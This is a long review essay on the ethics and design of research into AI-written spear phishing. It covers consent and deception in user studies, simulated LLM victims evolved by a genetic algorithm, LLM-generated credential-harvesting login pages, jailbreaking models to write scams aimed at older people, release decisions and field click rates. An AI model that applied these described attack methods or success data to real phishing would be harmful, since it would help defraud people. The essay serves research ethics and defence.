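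Participants then explained what had made their highest-rated and lowest-rated emails convincing or suspicious. Personal details came up in 46 percent of the 701 explanations the researchers could interpret, and about a third of the comments on these details were negative. One participant received an email about lesson plans and wrote, "I don't do lesson plans". Others noticed that a real request would have come by phone or through Microsoft Teams. Francia and colleagues conclude that personal details make an email more convincing when they fit the recipient's work but reveal it as fake when they don't.

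A study in people's real inboxes could hardly have produced this comparison, because an employee who received eight personal phishing emails in half an hour could not be expected to respond to the eighth as they did to the first. Heiding and colleagues also asked participants why they had clicked, but each participant had received only one type of email.

The emails that mentioned the coworker were the most effective, with 47.3 percent of responses choosing the link, compared with 31.0 percent for emails from a department or organisation. But all 300 emails that mentioned the coworker were at Level 4, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of the coworker's name from that of the other details. GPT-4o chose the senders itself and never posed as the coworker.

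### The consent page and the limits of a survey

Francia and colleagues considered a field experiment but rejected it because sending deceptive emails about real colleagues and projects to real workplaces would have put participants, their coworkers and their employers at risk. This objection is stronger for Level 4 emails than for ordinary phishing, because a coworker whose name makes a fake email believable becomes part of the experiment without consenting and may have to explain the email to confused colleagues.

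On the consent page, the researchers told participants that they would evaluate fictional spear phishing messages written by an AI. They named GPT-4o and explained how they would store the data and for how long. They also described the privacy risk, asked people not to enter anything confidential, and said that participants could withdraw at any time. An ethics board approved the study, which the researchers describe as minimal risk.

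Francia and colleagues held no debriefing because participants already knew that the messages were simulated, and none had reached a real inbox. That is reasonable, since a debriefing mainly corrects false beliefs that researchers have created. But the team also lists the risk that a participant might later remember a simulated message as real, and a reminder on the last page would have taken little effort.

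Informing the participants did not solve every ethical problem either. The coworkers never consented, but their first names and details of their projects went to OpenAI. The researchers asked for first names only and treated them as other people's personal data. They acknowledge that OpenAI may have kept the text for up to 30 days, and that they had no documented procedure for screening emails before participants saw them.

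The researchers concede a good deal about what their survey can show:

- It cannot estimate how many people would click in real life. Participants stated an intention, and they knew that every email was fake.
- Questions about phishing at the start may have made them more suspicious than usual.
- There were no genuine emails in the set, so the survey cannot show how well people tell phishing from honest mail.
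- Participants could not choose to ignore an email, or to investigate it first and report it later.

Their study is one of the best disclosed studies, but they do not think such studies are enough. They recommend that later studies measure actual clicks, and cite a field experiment by Czybik and colleagues, with around 7,700 recipients, as the closest test of how well such attacks work in practice.

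Careful design can reduce some of these problems. In *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* (2024), participants played a character called Martin and thought aloud as they went through his inbox. In a first pilot, the researchers asked how legitimate each email seemed. They found that participants made a quick judgement and then looked for reasons to support it, so they switched to asking how participants felt about receiving the email. The new question didn't hint at fraud, but participants still knew the inbox wasn't their own.

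### Simulated victims

Using no human participants is a stricter way to avoid deceiving people. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that runs on a researcher's own computer, as both the attacker and the target.

The simulation starts with 15 attack strategies, each a short description of how to persuade someone to visit a website. The model writes three social media messages for each strategy. Then, in the role of the recipient, it reads each message, writes its reasoning and rates from 1 to 10 how likely it would be to visit the link. The strategy's score is the average rating.

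A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, produces the next 15 strategies. It keeps the three best, makes nine by combining existing strategies, and makes three by altering a strategy to fit a randomly chosen psychological theory. The researchers ran 30 rounds and so collected 1,350 ratings in a single run, nearly as many as Francia and colleagues collected from 180 people.

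The median strategy scored about 4.6 in the first round and 7.0 in the last. Sato and colleagues then gave the simulated victim official British advice on spotting scams. Scores still rose, but more slowly. In another experiment, they updated the victim's knowledge after each round, using the messages that had worked best. Scores fell sharply at first, recovered, dropped again around round 17 and were rising again by the end.

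These curves describe people only if people react as the model does, which nobody has shown. Sato and colleagues say the effect on real humans is uncertain and psychologists disagree about whether language models can stand in for human participants. Sato's team plans experiments with people to check.

There are reasons to expect a mismatch between the simulated victim's responses and those of real people. The algorithm selects whatever raises the score, whether that works through a human weakness or a quirk of the simulated victim. The same small model writes and judges the messages, so it may score its own style higher. One late strategy included a psychological concept that the researchers admit may have been meaningless in that context, yet the resulting message scored a 7. The links also led to an invented product page at Amazon's real web address, so a careful person might see no reason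 not to click.

For some purposes, simulated victims need only rank messages in the same order as people do. Researchers could then use them to discard weak messages and test only the rest on volunteers. To check that the rankings match, researchers need human ratings, which they can collect through a disclosed survey. But agreement with a survey would show only that the model predicts what informed people say they would do.

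The simulation also leaves attack material behind. Sato and colleagues withheld their working code but published the prompt templates.

### The danger to people outside the study

Defenders of deception can reply that this caution protects participants but puts other people at risk. *To Deceive or not to Deceive* notes that people tend to behave differently when they know they are being monitored. If informed participants are more careful than usual, a disclosed study will make a model look less dangerous than it is. A provider may then release it with weak safeguards, and a bank may spend too little on protection. People who were never in the study may lose money as a result, and they had no chance to refuse that risk either.

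This objection is serious, but it assumes that the error always goes in one direction. Survey participants risk nothing by choosing to open a link, so some may say they would click when in real life they would hesitate. Francia and colleagues' participants also typed in accurate details about themselves, whereas an attacker has to find those details and will sometimes get them wrong. In that respect the survey may overstate the danger. Providers and banks don't know the direction of the error, so they can't allow for it.

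The objection also matters less when a provider is only comparing a new model with an old one, since suspicion may affect both results equally. It matters more if the provider has promised not to release a model that fools more than a certain share of people, because a survey cannot measure the share a model fools.

The number of people at risk of fraud does not by itself settle what researchers may do to participants. Medical researchers could learn faster by enrolling patients without their consent, but the benefit to future patients does not normally justify this. Anyone who accepts that rule in medicine has to explain why fraud research is different. The usual answer is that a fake email does far less harm than a drug, but this does not address the objection to using people without their consent.

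### Consent now, deception later

Advance agreement is a compromise between the two positions. People consent to being deceived at some unspecified later time, and the researchers wait until the participants have stopped expecting it. Participants know what they have agreed to but aren't told which message is fake.

Heiding and colleagues did not use this design, because they never warned their recruits that they might be told something untrue. Figueiredo and colleagues came closer, but their participants played a role in a single short session.

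A closer example is *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), a study of the emails that websites send after a new login. Researchers recruited people from a commercial survey panel who had said they were willing to take part in studies involving deception. They told participants the study was about mental rotation, the ability to turn shapes in one's mind, and had them create an account on the study's website. They told one group to expect the next email in 14 days. After seven days, the 119 people in that group who later completed the study received an alert in their personal inboxes about a login that had never happened.

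The researchers debriefed everyone, including those who dropped out, and assured the group that their accounts had never been at risk. They offered to let people leave early with full pay, but nobody accepted, and they received no complaints. None of the researchers worked at an institution with an ethics board, so they followed the Menlo Report instead.

The alert did not try to steal anything, so it was not phishing, but a test of phishing emails could use the same design. The design's weak point is that participants had told a panel company, perhaps long before, that they would accept deception in general, and the researchers then gave them a false account of this study. Someone who would accept a misleading puzzle might not accept a false security alert in a personal inbox.

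Volunteers at Carnegie Mellon University had a much better idea of what they were being studied for. In *Results from "Help Us Protect the Carnegie Mellon Community from Identity Theft"*, Blair, Cranor and Kumaraguru (2009) describe inviting all students and staff to sign up for a study of anti-phishing training. Over 28 days, they sent 515 volunteers seven simulated spear phishing messages, along with three genuine messages from the university's security office. The researchers do not report exactly what they told volunteers about the messages, so it is unclear whether the volunteers had agreed to be deceived or only to help with research on identity theft.

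On the first day, about half of the volunteers clicked, including 52.3 percent of those who would receive no training and 48.4 percent of those who would. By day 28, the rates were 44.2 percent for the untrained group and 24.5 percent for the trained group. People who had signed up for a project on identity theft could evidently still be fooled, and the researchers could still measure the effect of training. But they had no comparison group of people who had never signed up, so they could not tell how much the invitation had lowered the click rates.

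The volunteers do not seem to have resented the tests. Of the 280 who completed the final survey, 80 percent recommended that the university continue the training. The 235 who did not complete it may have been less enthusiastic, and people who volunteer for such a project are probably more tolerant than those who ignore the invitation. This self-selection is the main scientific drawback of asking for consent in advance. In favour of asking, CAIDA's blogger adds that researchers who insist on deception have not tried to find out how long the effect of a consent form lasts. If it fades within a few weeks, they could get people's consent and wait before testing them.

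### Would such a study be exempt from review?

A deceptive study can also qualify for the Common Rule's exemption for benign behavioural interventions, section 46.104(d)(3), if participants agree in advance to be deceived. Under the Social Security Administration's version, participants must have authorised the deception, so a test on staff who don't know that a study exists cannot qualify.

Even when people have agreed to take part, the advisory committee whose recommendations HHS published also limits the whole intervention to a single day. A study that sends one phishing email could meet this limit, even if the researchers collect answers for weeks afterwards, but a study that sends seven messages over 28 days could not. The committee also limits data collection to what participants say, write or enter, and to observation of them, and it rejects an example in which a fitness tracker records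 people's steps. A server that automatically records clicks might count as observation or might be too much like the tracker.

Privacy is also a problem, because a list of employees who clicked could damage their reputation or their prospects at work. Researchers would have to record the results without names or have a board carry out a limited review of how they protect the data.

The hardest condition to meet is that the researchers have no reason to expect offence or embarrassment. UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3 Guidance* (2023) adds a requirement that the withheld information be unlikely to affect people's willingness to take part. A form that mentions only "some deception" would probably fail this test, since many people would want to know that it meant phishing. A form that announces simulated phishing at an unspecified time would do better, because it withholds only the message's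 date and appearance.

A study that does not qualify for the exemption can still go to an ethics board. The more specific consent form also helps there, because someone who has read "we will try to trick you during the next two months" has the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part, and can refuse.

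## The case for reviewing the attack material as well as the treatment of participants

A third view of this research is that somebody should review the prompts, messages and code as carefully as the consent form. Someone who signs a form saying "we will try to trick you during the next two months" accepts a risk to themselves, but cannot accept one on behalf of the people who may later receive emails from the same tool. Supporters of this view may disagree about whether participants must know a study's purpose, but they argue that a team can treat every participant well and still leave behind a better phishing tool.

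Reviewing how a study treats its participants may reveal little about the attack material it produces. For *PHISHGEN*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models generate imitations of the login pages of Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and the American bank Wells Fargo. Sixty-one people from Prolific compared screenshots of some of these pages with the real ones and rated how similar they looked. An ethics board approved the procedure, the participants gave informed consent, and none of them entered a password. By the end, the team also had 10,889 pages that could capture and save a visitor's login details, out of 28,121 that it tested.

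### How a stakeholder analysis works

Stakeholder analysis, which means listing everyone a study may affect and weighing its benefits and harms for each, is the usual proposal for bringing such material under review. Davis and colleagues describe it as a process that runs alongside the research:

1. As soon as the team has a research goal, it lists the people and institutions the work could affect.
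2. It separates direct stakeholders, who take part in the research or deal with the team, from indirect ones, who may feel the consequences without any contact.
3. It works out how each of them is exposed. The topic largely determines who is at risk, and the method determines how. An interview study about companies' security practices can expose the people interviewed, while a scan of software for flaws can expose everyone who uses that software.
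4. Once the detailed design exists, the team goes through the list again, because a new dataset or delivery route can bring in new people.
5. It weighs the harms and benefits, then changes the design or the publication plan where necessary.

The guide mostly covers the listing. USENIX's ethics guidelines for its 2026 conference go further on the weighing. Researchers must describe separately how the study and its publication may affect each stakeholder. They count violations of rights as well as tangible harms such as lost money, and they report the harms they could not reduce. They then justify both the decision to do the research and the decision to publish it. Under the guidelines, the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do a study, or to finish it and not publish.

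Attackers belong on the list too, although the text of three of the guide's four worked examples classifies them as direct rather than indirect stakeholders. The label probably doesn't matter, because the reason to list attackers is to make a team consider how a hostile reader would use each of its outputs, not to protect attackers' interests.

### An invented spear phishing study

Suppose a university team wants to know whether spear phishing works better when the email mentions a colleague. Two hundred office workers at several hospitals agree to receive a simulated attack at some point in the next two months. A tool searches the web for each volunteer, picks a colleague, and has a commercial language model write an email that looks like a notice from a well-known file-sharing service. Volunteers who click the link in the email see a debriefing page. The team plans to publish its paper,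 the tool, the prompts and the emails.

| Stakeholder | Effect of running the study | Effect of publishing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Possible embarrassment; the team holds a profile of each | Readers may recognise them from the emails |
| Named coworkers | The tool uses their names without asking; they may have to explain an email they know nothing about | Their names and projects enter a public dataset |
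| Imitated brand | Confused recipients may complain to it | Anyone can copy a tested imitation of its notices |
| Provider | Its staff may investigate the requests as misuse | Critics and criminals learn what its model will write, but the provider can use the same examples to improve safeguards |
| Future victims | None | They may receive more convincing emails, or benefit from better filters and training |
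| Attackers | None | They get a working tool and evidence of what succeeds |

Future victims of the attack material could lose the most, but nothing happens to them during the study, so a reviewer who looks only at how the study is conducted has no reason to consider them.

The first pass through the list, before the design is fixed, can remove some problems with little effort. The team could invent a file-sharing service to avoid using a real company's name, though this would make the attack somewhat less realistic. It could also ask each volunteer to nominate a colleague who is willing to be mentioned, though the two might then talk about the study and spoil it.

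The second pass should catch the tool, which by then can find the colleagues of almost anyone with a public job.

Weighing consequences and respecting rights lead to different conclusions about the named coworkers, because one harmless email affects them very little, but nobody asked their permission. USENIX tells researchers whose analyses conflict to explain which one they followed and why.

The team could reasonably run the study with consenting coworkers and publish the click rates with advice for hospitals, but keep the tool and the emails private. Another team could defend publishing the prompts as well. The analysis does not estimate how many future victims would result from publishing the tool, so people can fill in the same table and disagree. Whether to warn the provider before publication is a separate question.

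This allows two kinds of failure. A team can name attackers as stakeholders and then dismiss them in one sentence. Davis and colleagues worry more that reviewers will block research over "overblown hypothetical" harms while criminals, who answer to no ethics board, keep improving their methods. Both failures are easier when nobody has to say what the published material would add.

### What researchers have released and withheld

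Researchers make very different decisions about similar material. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested whether six models would write scam messages aimed at older people. They then sent AI-written emails to 108 senior volunteers, 12 of whom clicked at least one link. Their release plan is the most open of the three below.

| Study | Public, or planned to be | Withheld | Reason given |
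|---|---|---|---|
| Francia and colleagues | The prompt with placeholders for personal details; twelve altered sample emails; analysis code; anonymised ratings | Participants' data, original emails, written comments | To avoid making real attacks easier and to protect the people and workplaces named |
| Ji and colleagues | Simplified prompts; the code that queries the models | Full prompts and generated pages, after a temporary period for checking | To limit direct misuse while letting others reproduce the work |
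| Heiding and Lermen | All relevant code and datasets from the test of safeguards | Nothing specified | None |

The case for withholding personal data is the easiest to make. Francia and colleagues kept no key that would link the public ratings to individuals. They accept that withholding this data prevents anyone outside the team from repeating the analyses that used participants' age, gender or written comments.

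Their decision to print the prompt is less clear-cut. They write that they do not release ready-to-use prompts, but the one they print lacks only the personal details. The placeholders protect the participants' privacy but do little to prevent misuse, because readers can fill them in. A better defence of printing the prompt is that anyone who uses chatbots regularly could write a similar one in a few minutes.

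Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) also print their prompts in an appendix to *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They wanted a cautious estimate of what an ordinary attacker could achieve, so they used models that anyone can download and did not try to perfect the attack. Because they had not optimised the prompts, publishing them was less risky.

Ji and colleagues argue that their study gives nobody new capabilities, because everything they used except the access keys is public. That is hard to reconcile with their plan to remove the full prompts and pages from public access. If the prompts added nothing, there would be no reason to remove them. By testing thousands of pages, the team added knowledge of which combinations of prompt and model produce pages that work. Its comparison of the 14 models stays in the paper, and anyone who copied the prompts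 while they were public can keep them.

Heiding and Lermen could have given good reasons for their plan to release "all relevant code and datasets." With the full set of requests, a provider can repeat the test on its next model, and other researchers can check the program that decided whether each answer counted as a refusal. But their ethics statement deals only with the volunteers, so although the decision may well be right, a reader cannot tell whether anyone weighed it. It also isn't clear whether the release would include the scam messages the models wrote, which would be more useful to a fraudster than the scoring code.

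### What does publication add?

Many people who write about open AI models decide such cases by marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the added risk of releasing AI openly, compared with the risk from existing alternatives. For a phishing study, this means comparing what attackers could do with the published material to what they can already do without it.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) divides the test into six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. For the hospital tool they would look like this:

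1. Specify the threat, for example a small fraud ring that wants to send personal emails to hospital staff.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the tool.
3. Describe the defences that exist, such as spam filters and staff training.
4. Present evidence of what the release would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations of AI models still do not systematically compare them with existing tools.

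Ji and colleagues compared AI-generated pages with phishing kits, which are packages of ready-made files for setting up a fake website. An industry group had collected 4,409 kits between 2021 and 2025, and 64 of them imitated the same four brands as the AI-generated pages. When the team ran these 64 kits, 37 (58 percent) captured and stored login details, compared with 39 percent of the AI-generated pages. Three of the 14 models had higher success rates than the kits, between 71 and 90 percent.

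A criminal who wants to imitate Facebook gains little from published AI-generated phishing pages, because a phishing kit is enough. The pages could be more useful for imitating a small regional bank, since there may be no kit for it, but the study did not test obscure brands.

The same paper reports two earlier analyses of the kits criminals use. In one, 90 percent of the kits shared at least 90 percent of their code with another kit. In the other, kits with the same landing page appeared on an average of 47 web domains. These findings could support either side. Attackers are already well supplied, which lowers the risk added by another tool. But they also copy whatever works, so a good tool from a university could spread quickly.

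In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), the journal version of the experiment with 101 recruits, Heiding and colleagues estimate that their complete spear phishing system took about 260 hours to develop. At $62 an hour for a machine learning engineer, that comes to $16,120, which is roughly what a criminal would save if the team gave the system away.

In their model, the saving also changes who can profit. With their middle estimate of how often a click pays off, each automated email brings in about $1.72 on average. Running the tool and a minute of work at the global average wage cost about nine cents per email. A phisher who has to build the tool must target 9,878 people to break even, while one with a free copy profits, on average, from the first email.

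The figure of 9,878 is very uncertain. It falls to 2,832 or rises to 45,860 under other assumptions about how often a click pays off. The 260 hours is also the time it took academics working part-time with older models. Someone with a current AI coding assistant would surely need less, so a published tool saves less and less time.

A prompt saves an attacker minutes and a complete tool may save weeks, which is a good reason to judge them separately. Different material also helps different attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to use a publication but not to discover its contents themselves. Code that works without changes extends this zone to people with very little skill, while an insight without code is useful mainly to capable groups that had missed it.

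### Problems with the test

Small increases in risk can add up to a large one, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "boiling frog" problem. If every team compares its tool only with the one before, each release looks harmless, but after twenty releases criminals have something no one would have agreed to publish all at once. The report proposes setting a level of tolerable risk first and comparing each release with that, but nobody has set such a level for phishing tools.

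Researchers also often argue that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think this argument should not count. A team may consider that criminals would discover something independently, but it should not justify publishing by pointing to other researchers, who can use the same excuse. They suggest that each team ask which decision it would want the whole field to adopt.

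This advice is right, but it is hard to apply once another team has published, because the material is already available and a second copy makes it only slightly more so. The advice is most useful to a team that would be the first to publish.

The six-step test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* also leaves out the benefits of openness and the downsides of keeping something closed, and the paper acknowledges that the test therefore cannot decide a release by itself. A dataset with a small marginal risk and no use to anyone should stay private, while a riskier one may be worth publishing if it greatly improves spam filters.

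### Arguments for and against openness

The scientific argument for openness is that other people must be able to repeat the work. This matters more than usual here because models change quickly. A result about GPT-4o is weak evidence about the models people use now, but a researcher with the original prompt and settings can repeat the test on a new model in an afternoon.

Defenders need examples too. In the journal version of their study, Heiding and colleagues gave two models 381 emails and asked how suspicious each one was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51 of the AI-written phishing emails aimed at real people. GPT-4o flagged 15 percent of them. A company choosing an email filter would want to know about a difference like that, and it can't find out without a set of realistic phishing emails. (Claude raised no false alarms, but there were only 18 genuine emails, so its true rate of false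 alarms could still be a nuisance.)

Some defences also copy the attackers' methods. In *A Defensive Mirroring Framework for Explainable Detection of AI-Enabled Spear Phishing*, Stavrakas, Crichigno and Hikmet present a detection system that reuses attackers' method of researching targets with language models. Trainers could also use realistic examples. Francia and colleagues suggest matching the examples to employees' jobs and having a researcher check each one for unsafe or invasive content.

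Those who favour restriction reply that attackers can use the same resources, for example by running an email through a published detector and rewriting it until it passes. They also argue that automation makes larger attacks practical. When Heiding and colleagues did their tool's work by hand for four targets, it took about 34 minutes per target. The tool did it for about four cents. Someone with a list of ten thousand names would never do this by hand, but could leave the tool running overnight.

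AI researchers had a similar argument in 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, and at first held back the larger versions for fear of mass-produced fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed their arguments from software security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the manufacturer time to fix them. They argued that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed something to study. For these reasons, a University of Washington team published the code for Grover, a model it had built to write fake news, though for some months researchers had to request the largest version by email.

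Shevlane and Dafoe argued that the comparison with software was misleading. A manufacturer can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user. But criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no update can fix. Detection did not solve the problem either. The Grover team found that when it filtered out the articles its own detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many such articles. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

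Anyone can now download models far better than GPT-2, so withholding it gained only limited time. The point about repairs holds up better. Phishing exploits trust between colleagues, which workplaces need and so cannot simply remove. Email weaknesses are partly repairable, though, because a large email service can improve its filter for all its customers at once.

Shevlane and Dafoe also pointed out that researchers can choose how much to publish, from basic findings through code and datasets to easy-to-use tools. This makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. To repeat an experiment on emails, other researchers need the prompts, the settings and the name of the model. To test filters, they need sample emails, which can be addressed to invented people. In Heiding and colleagues' test, 250 of the 381 emails were. None of this requires a public tool that looks up a stranger, writes to them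 and sends the message. The main exception is checking claims about the tool itself, such as its cost per email or how often it profiles the wrong person. Someone has to run the tool to do that, but it doesn't have to be public.

### Conferences that require researchers to share their material

Researchers cannot always choose whether to release attack material, because some conferences require them to publish the datasets, code and other material behind a paper, which computer scientists call artifacts, as a condition of acceptance. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, a page for people preparing artifacts, states that authors who do not share theirs "publicly and permanently" face immediate rejection, even after conditional acceptance, and lists no exceptions.

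The conference's 2026 call for papers was less strict. Authors could withhold artifacts if they explained why, and one accepted reason was to stop criminals from using an attack "before defenses are deployed". This wording suits software flaws, which are usually safe to publish once users have installed the fix, but it is poorly suited to social engineering. People will never be able to install a fix against a plausible email from a colleague, so a team could read the exception as permanent or as not applying at all.

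USENIX has dropped that condition for 2027 and now accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to publish artifacts. It still asks authors to give the artifacts to the reviewers if at all possible, and the reviewers must keep them confidential. This is a sensible compromise for a phishing tool, because reviewers can check that it does what the paper claims without making it available to criminals. However, later researchers who want to repeat the study can't get the tool either.

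Under the 2027 rules, the appendix on open science is still compulsory, but the one on ethics is now only recommended. A team must therefore explain in writing why it is withholding a phishing tool, but not why it is publishing one, unless a reviewer asks. Reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. But if the attack material deserves review, releasing it needs a written reason at least as much as withholding it does.

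### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

Both sides are guessing about what criminals do with research. The most direct evidence would be a case in which investigators found fraudsters using a study's prompts or code. Neither Francia and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues cite such a case when they explain what they are withholding. Perhaps criminals don't need academic material, or perhaps nobody has looked for such cases.

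Checking whether criminals reuse published attack material would not be very difficult. Researchers already measure how much code phishing kits share with each other, and they could compare the same kits with the code from published studies. Prompts are harder to trace because researchers can infer little about them from a finished email. But model providers can see the prompts their customers send, so they could count how often the exact wording of a published prompt appears in the months after a paper comes out, particularly from accounts they later ban for fraud. They would miss anyone who runs a model on their own computer, as the attacker imagined by Czybik and colleagues does.

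An experiment could measure the effect without waiting for a crime. In an uplift study, which measures marginal risk, one group of volunteers might prepare a phishing campaign against an invented company using ordinary AI models and a search engine. A second group would also have the published research material. If the second group were no faster and its emails no better, the case for withholding the material would be weak. Researchers could test the benefit to defenders by training one spam filter with the published material and another without it, then comparing them on real phishing emails from the following months. Both tests should combine material from many papers, because a single paper may add too little to measure.

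## Whether hiding the purpose changes the results

Supporters of undisclosed studies and supporters of disclosed ones disagree partly about how much people change their behaviour when they know researchers are testing them with fake emails. Few researchers have tested this, though many assume an answer.

### Suspicion and skill

A warning can make people suspicious of everything, so that they reject more phishing emails but also more genuine ones. It can also make them read more carefully, so that they get better at telling the two apart. Signal detection theory, a method used in psychology, measures these effects separately. Let H be the share of phishing emails that someone flags, and F the share of genuine emails that they flag by mistake. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with z(50%) = 0. Then:

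- Skill at telling the emails apart is d′ = z(H) − z(F).
- Reluctance to flag anything is c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Suppose people who don't know about a study flag 60 percent of the phishing emails and 20 percent of the genuine ones, which gives d′ = 1.1 and c = 0.3. After a warning, they flag 80 percent of the phishing emails. If they also flag 40 percent of the genuine ones, d′ is still 1.1 and c falls to −0.3, so they are more suspicious but no better at telling the two kinds apart. If they still flag only 20 percent of the genuine ones, d′ rises to 1.7. Researchers can't distinguish these cases unless the study includes genuine emails.

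Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, in *Quantifying phishing susceptibility for detection and behavior decisions*, apply this theory to phishing. They treat judging whether an email is fraudulent and deciding what to do with it as separate tasks. The distinction is useful because someone may think an email is probably genuine and still phone the sender before clicking. In one experiment they also varied whether participants knew the proportion of phishing emails in the set, which people don't know for their own inboxes.

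### Experiments that informed only some people

In *Phishing for the Truth* (2013), Parsons and colleagues asked 117 people to manage 50 emails in a role-play, and told only half of them that the study was about recognising phishing. The informed half handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer over their decisions. They were better at telling phishing from genuine email, not just more likely to call an email phishing.

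*The design of phishing studies* concludes that such studies may not generalise well when participants know what they are looking for. *Why do some people manage phishing e‐mails better than others?*, a role-play experiment in a computer laboratory, also found that informed participants did better with phishing emails. At least two of the three papers describe the same 117 people, so together they provide less evidence than three separate experiments would. The uninformed participants were also playing a role, so the experiments can't show how much a warning changes what people do with their own email. *Phishing risks in a university student community* (2020), an Australian government report, notes that other researchers have questioned how far such priming prevents people from becoming victims.

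The best evidence from real inboxes comes from *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019). In late 2015, the researchers tested 10,929 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, who learned about the experiment only afterwards. They randomly assigned whole units of the ministry to four groups and sent all four a phishing email in mid-December. The first group had received nothing beforehand. The second had received three emails explaining what phishing is, how to recognise it and what to do about it, the last of them 12 days earlier. The third had received a simulated phishing email 40 days earlier and, later that day, a message revealing that it was fake. The fourth had received both the explanatory emails and the simulation.

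In the group without preparation, about a third of recipients clicked and 22 percent entered a password. The explanations lowered the click rate by 7 percentage points, and 16 percent entered a password. The earlier fake email lowered the click rate by 9 points, and 14 percent entered a password. Combining the two had little additional effect.

None of these groups knew about the study, so the experiment did not measure the effect of disclosing one. But the people who had received the earlier fake email did know that their employer sends such tests. Baillon and colleagues can't rule out that the earlier email worked because it made employees believe the ministry could see who gave away a password. Even so, the click rate fell by only about a quarter after 40 days.

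An accident in the same experiment supports the same conclusion. After the first fake email, one division posted a notice online saying the email was fake, and employees who had not received the email could also read the notice. When the researchers excluded that division, their estimate of the earlier email's effect on clicks rose from about 8 to 12 points. This rise would be expected if the notice alone had made people in the comparison group more careful, although the remaining groups were also less evenly matched.

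An employer who wants to know how many staff would click can't ignore a fall of a fifth to a quarter. But most of the behaviour remains, which weakens the claim that warning people makes a study worthless. A consent form might have a larger effect than the ministry's emails if the test comes the next day, or a smaller one if the form gives no advice on spotting fraud.

### Ratings, intentions and clicks

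Most disclosed studies also differ from real life because they show people an email that is already open and ask what they think of it or what they would do with it. Before a real click, the email has to arrive, and the recipient has to open it, believe it and find the time to act.

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, sent simulated phishing to 9,129 employees of a large American university, and only half opened it. Survey participants have to read every email, including those they would otherwise have left unopened, so a survey may overstate the danger. But some of the employees who had entered data told the researchers that they had been busy and stressed. Survey participants have nothing else to do, which may make them more careful than they would be at work.

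Hiding part of a survey's purpose does not remove these differences. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five AI models write emails tailored to 200 Instagram users, but never sent them. They thought that testing the emails on those users would raise substantial ethical concerns, so they showed a sample to 70 people recruited through Prolific instead. The consent form said that participants would judge the quality and suspiciousness of emails, but not that the study was about AI-generated phishing.

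Half of the participants rated how suspicious three AI-written phishing emails seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, and the other half rated three phishing emails from a collection of real attacks. Everyone also rated two genuine emails from the archive of the energy company Enron. The AI-written emails averaged 2.75 and the real attacks averaged 4.44. The participants who saw the AI-written emails gave the genuine ones an average of 3.11, so they found the genuine emails more suspicious than the AI-written ones.

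Concealing the role of AI was useful, since people who knew about it might have looked for signs of machine writing instead of fraud. But participants who are asked about suspiciousness learn that some emails may be suspect, which could help explain the high score for genuine ones. Participants also read static screenshots of emails written for strangers, so they could judge whether an email looked personal but not whether its details were right. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, wrong details gave many emails away.

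The choice of participants may matter as much as what they know. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues accepted only people who had completed more than 1,000 tasks on Prolific with an approval rate of at least 95 percent, and excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks. This is good practice in most surveys. But *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (2021), which tested screening methods on 600 people recruited online, points out that such checks may remove people who belong in phishing research, since someone who skims survey questions may well skim emails too.

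### 7,741 employees who knew that a test was coming

Czybik and colleagues ran a field experiment within the regular phishing training of TU Braunschweig, a German university, avoiding both the survey and complete secrecy. They collected the addresses of 7,741 employees and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. For 3,310 of these people, freely downloadable AI models turned web search results into a profile and wrote an email based on it. A senior researcher spent seven minutes writing a personal email to each of another 100.

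The remaining 600 people with public information, and everyone without any, received one of two generic emails. One was a message about passwords that the researchers adapted from an earlier exercise, and the other was an AI-written invitation to a survey.

| Type of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate (share of delivered emails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
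| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper's headline click rates are 3.9 percent for generic emails, 10.0 percent for AI-personalised ones and 24.2 percent for human-personalised ones. The 10.0 percent is a share of emails sent, while the other two are shares of emails delivered. AI personalisation cost about 3 cents per email, or roughly $120 for all 4,010 people with public information. The researchers had exempted their messages from the spam filter, but this probably made little difference, because the university's filters flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers ran the attacks through those filters.

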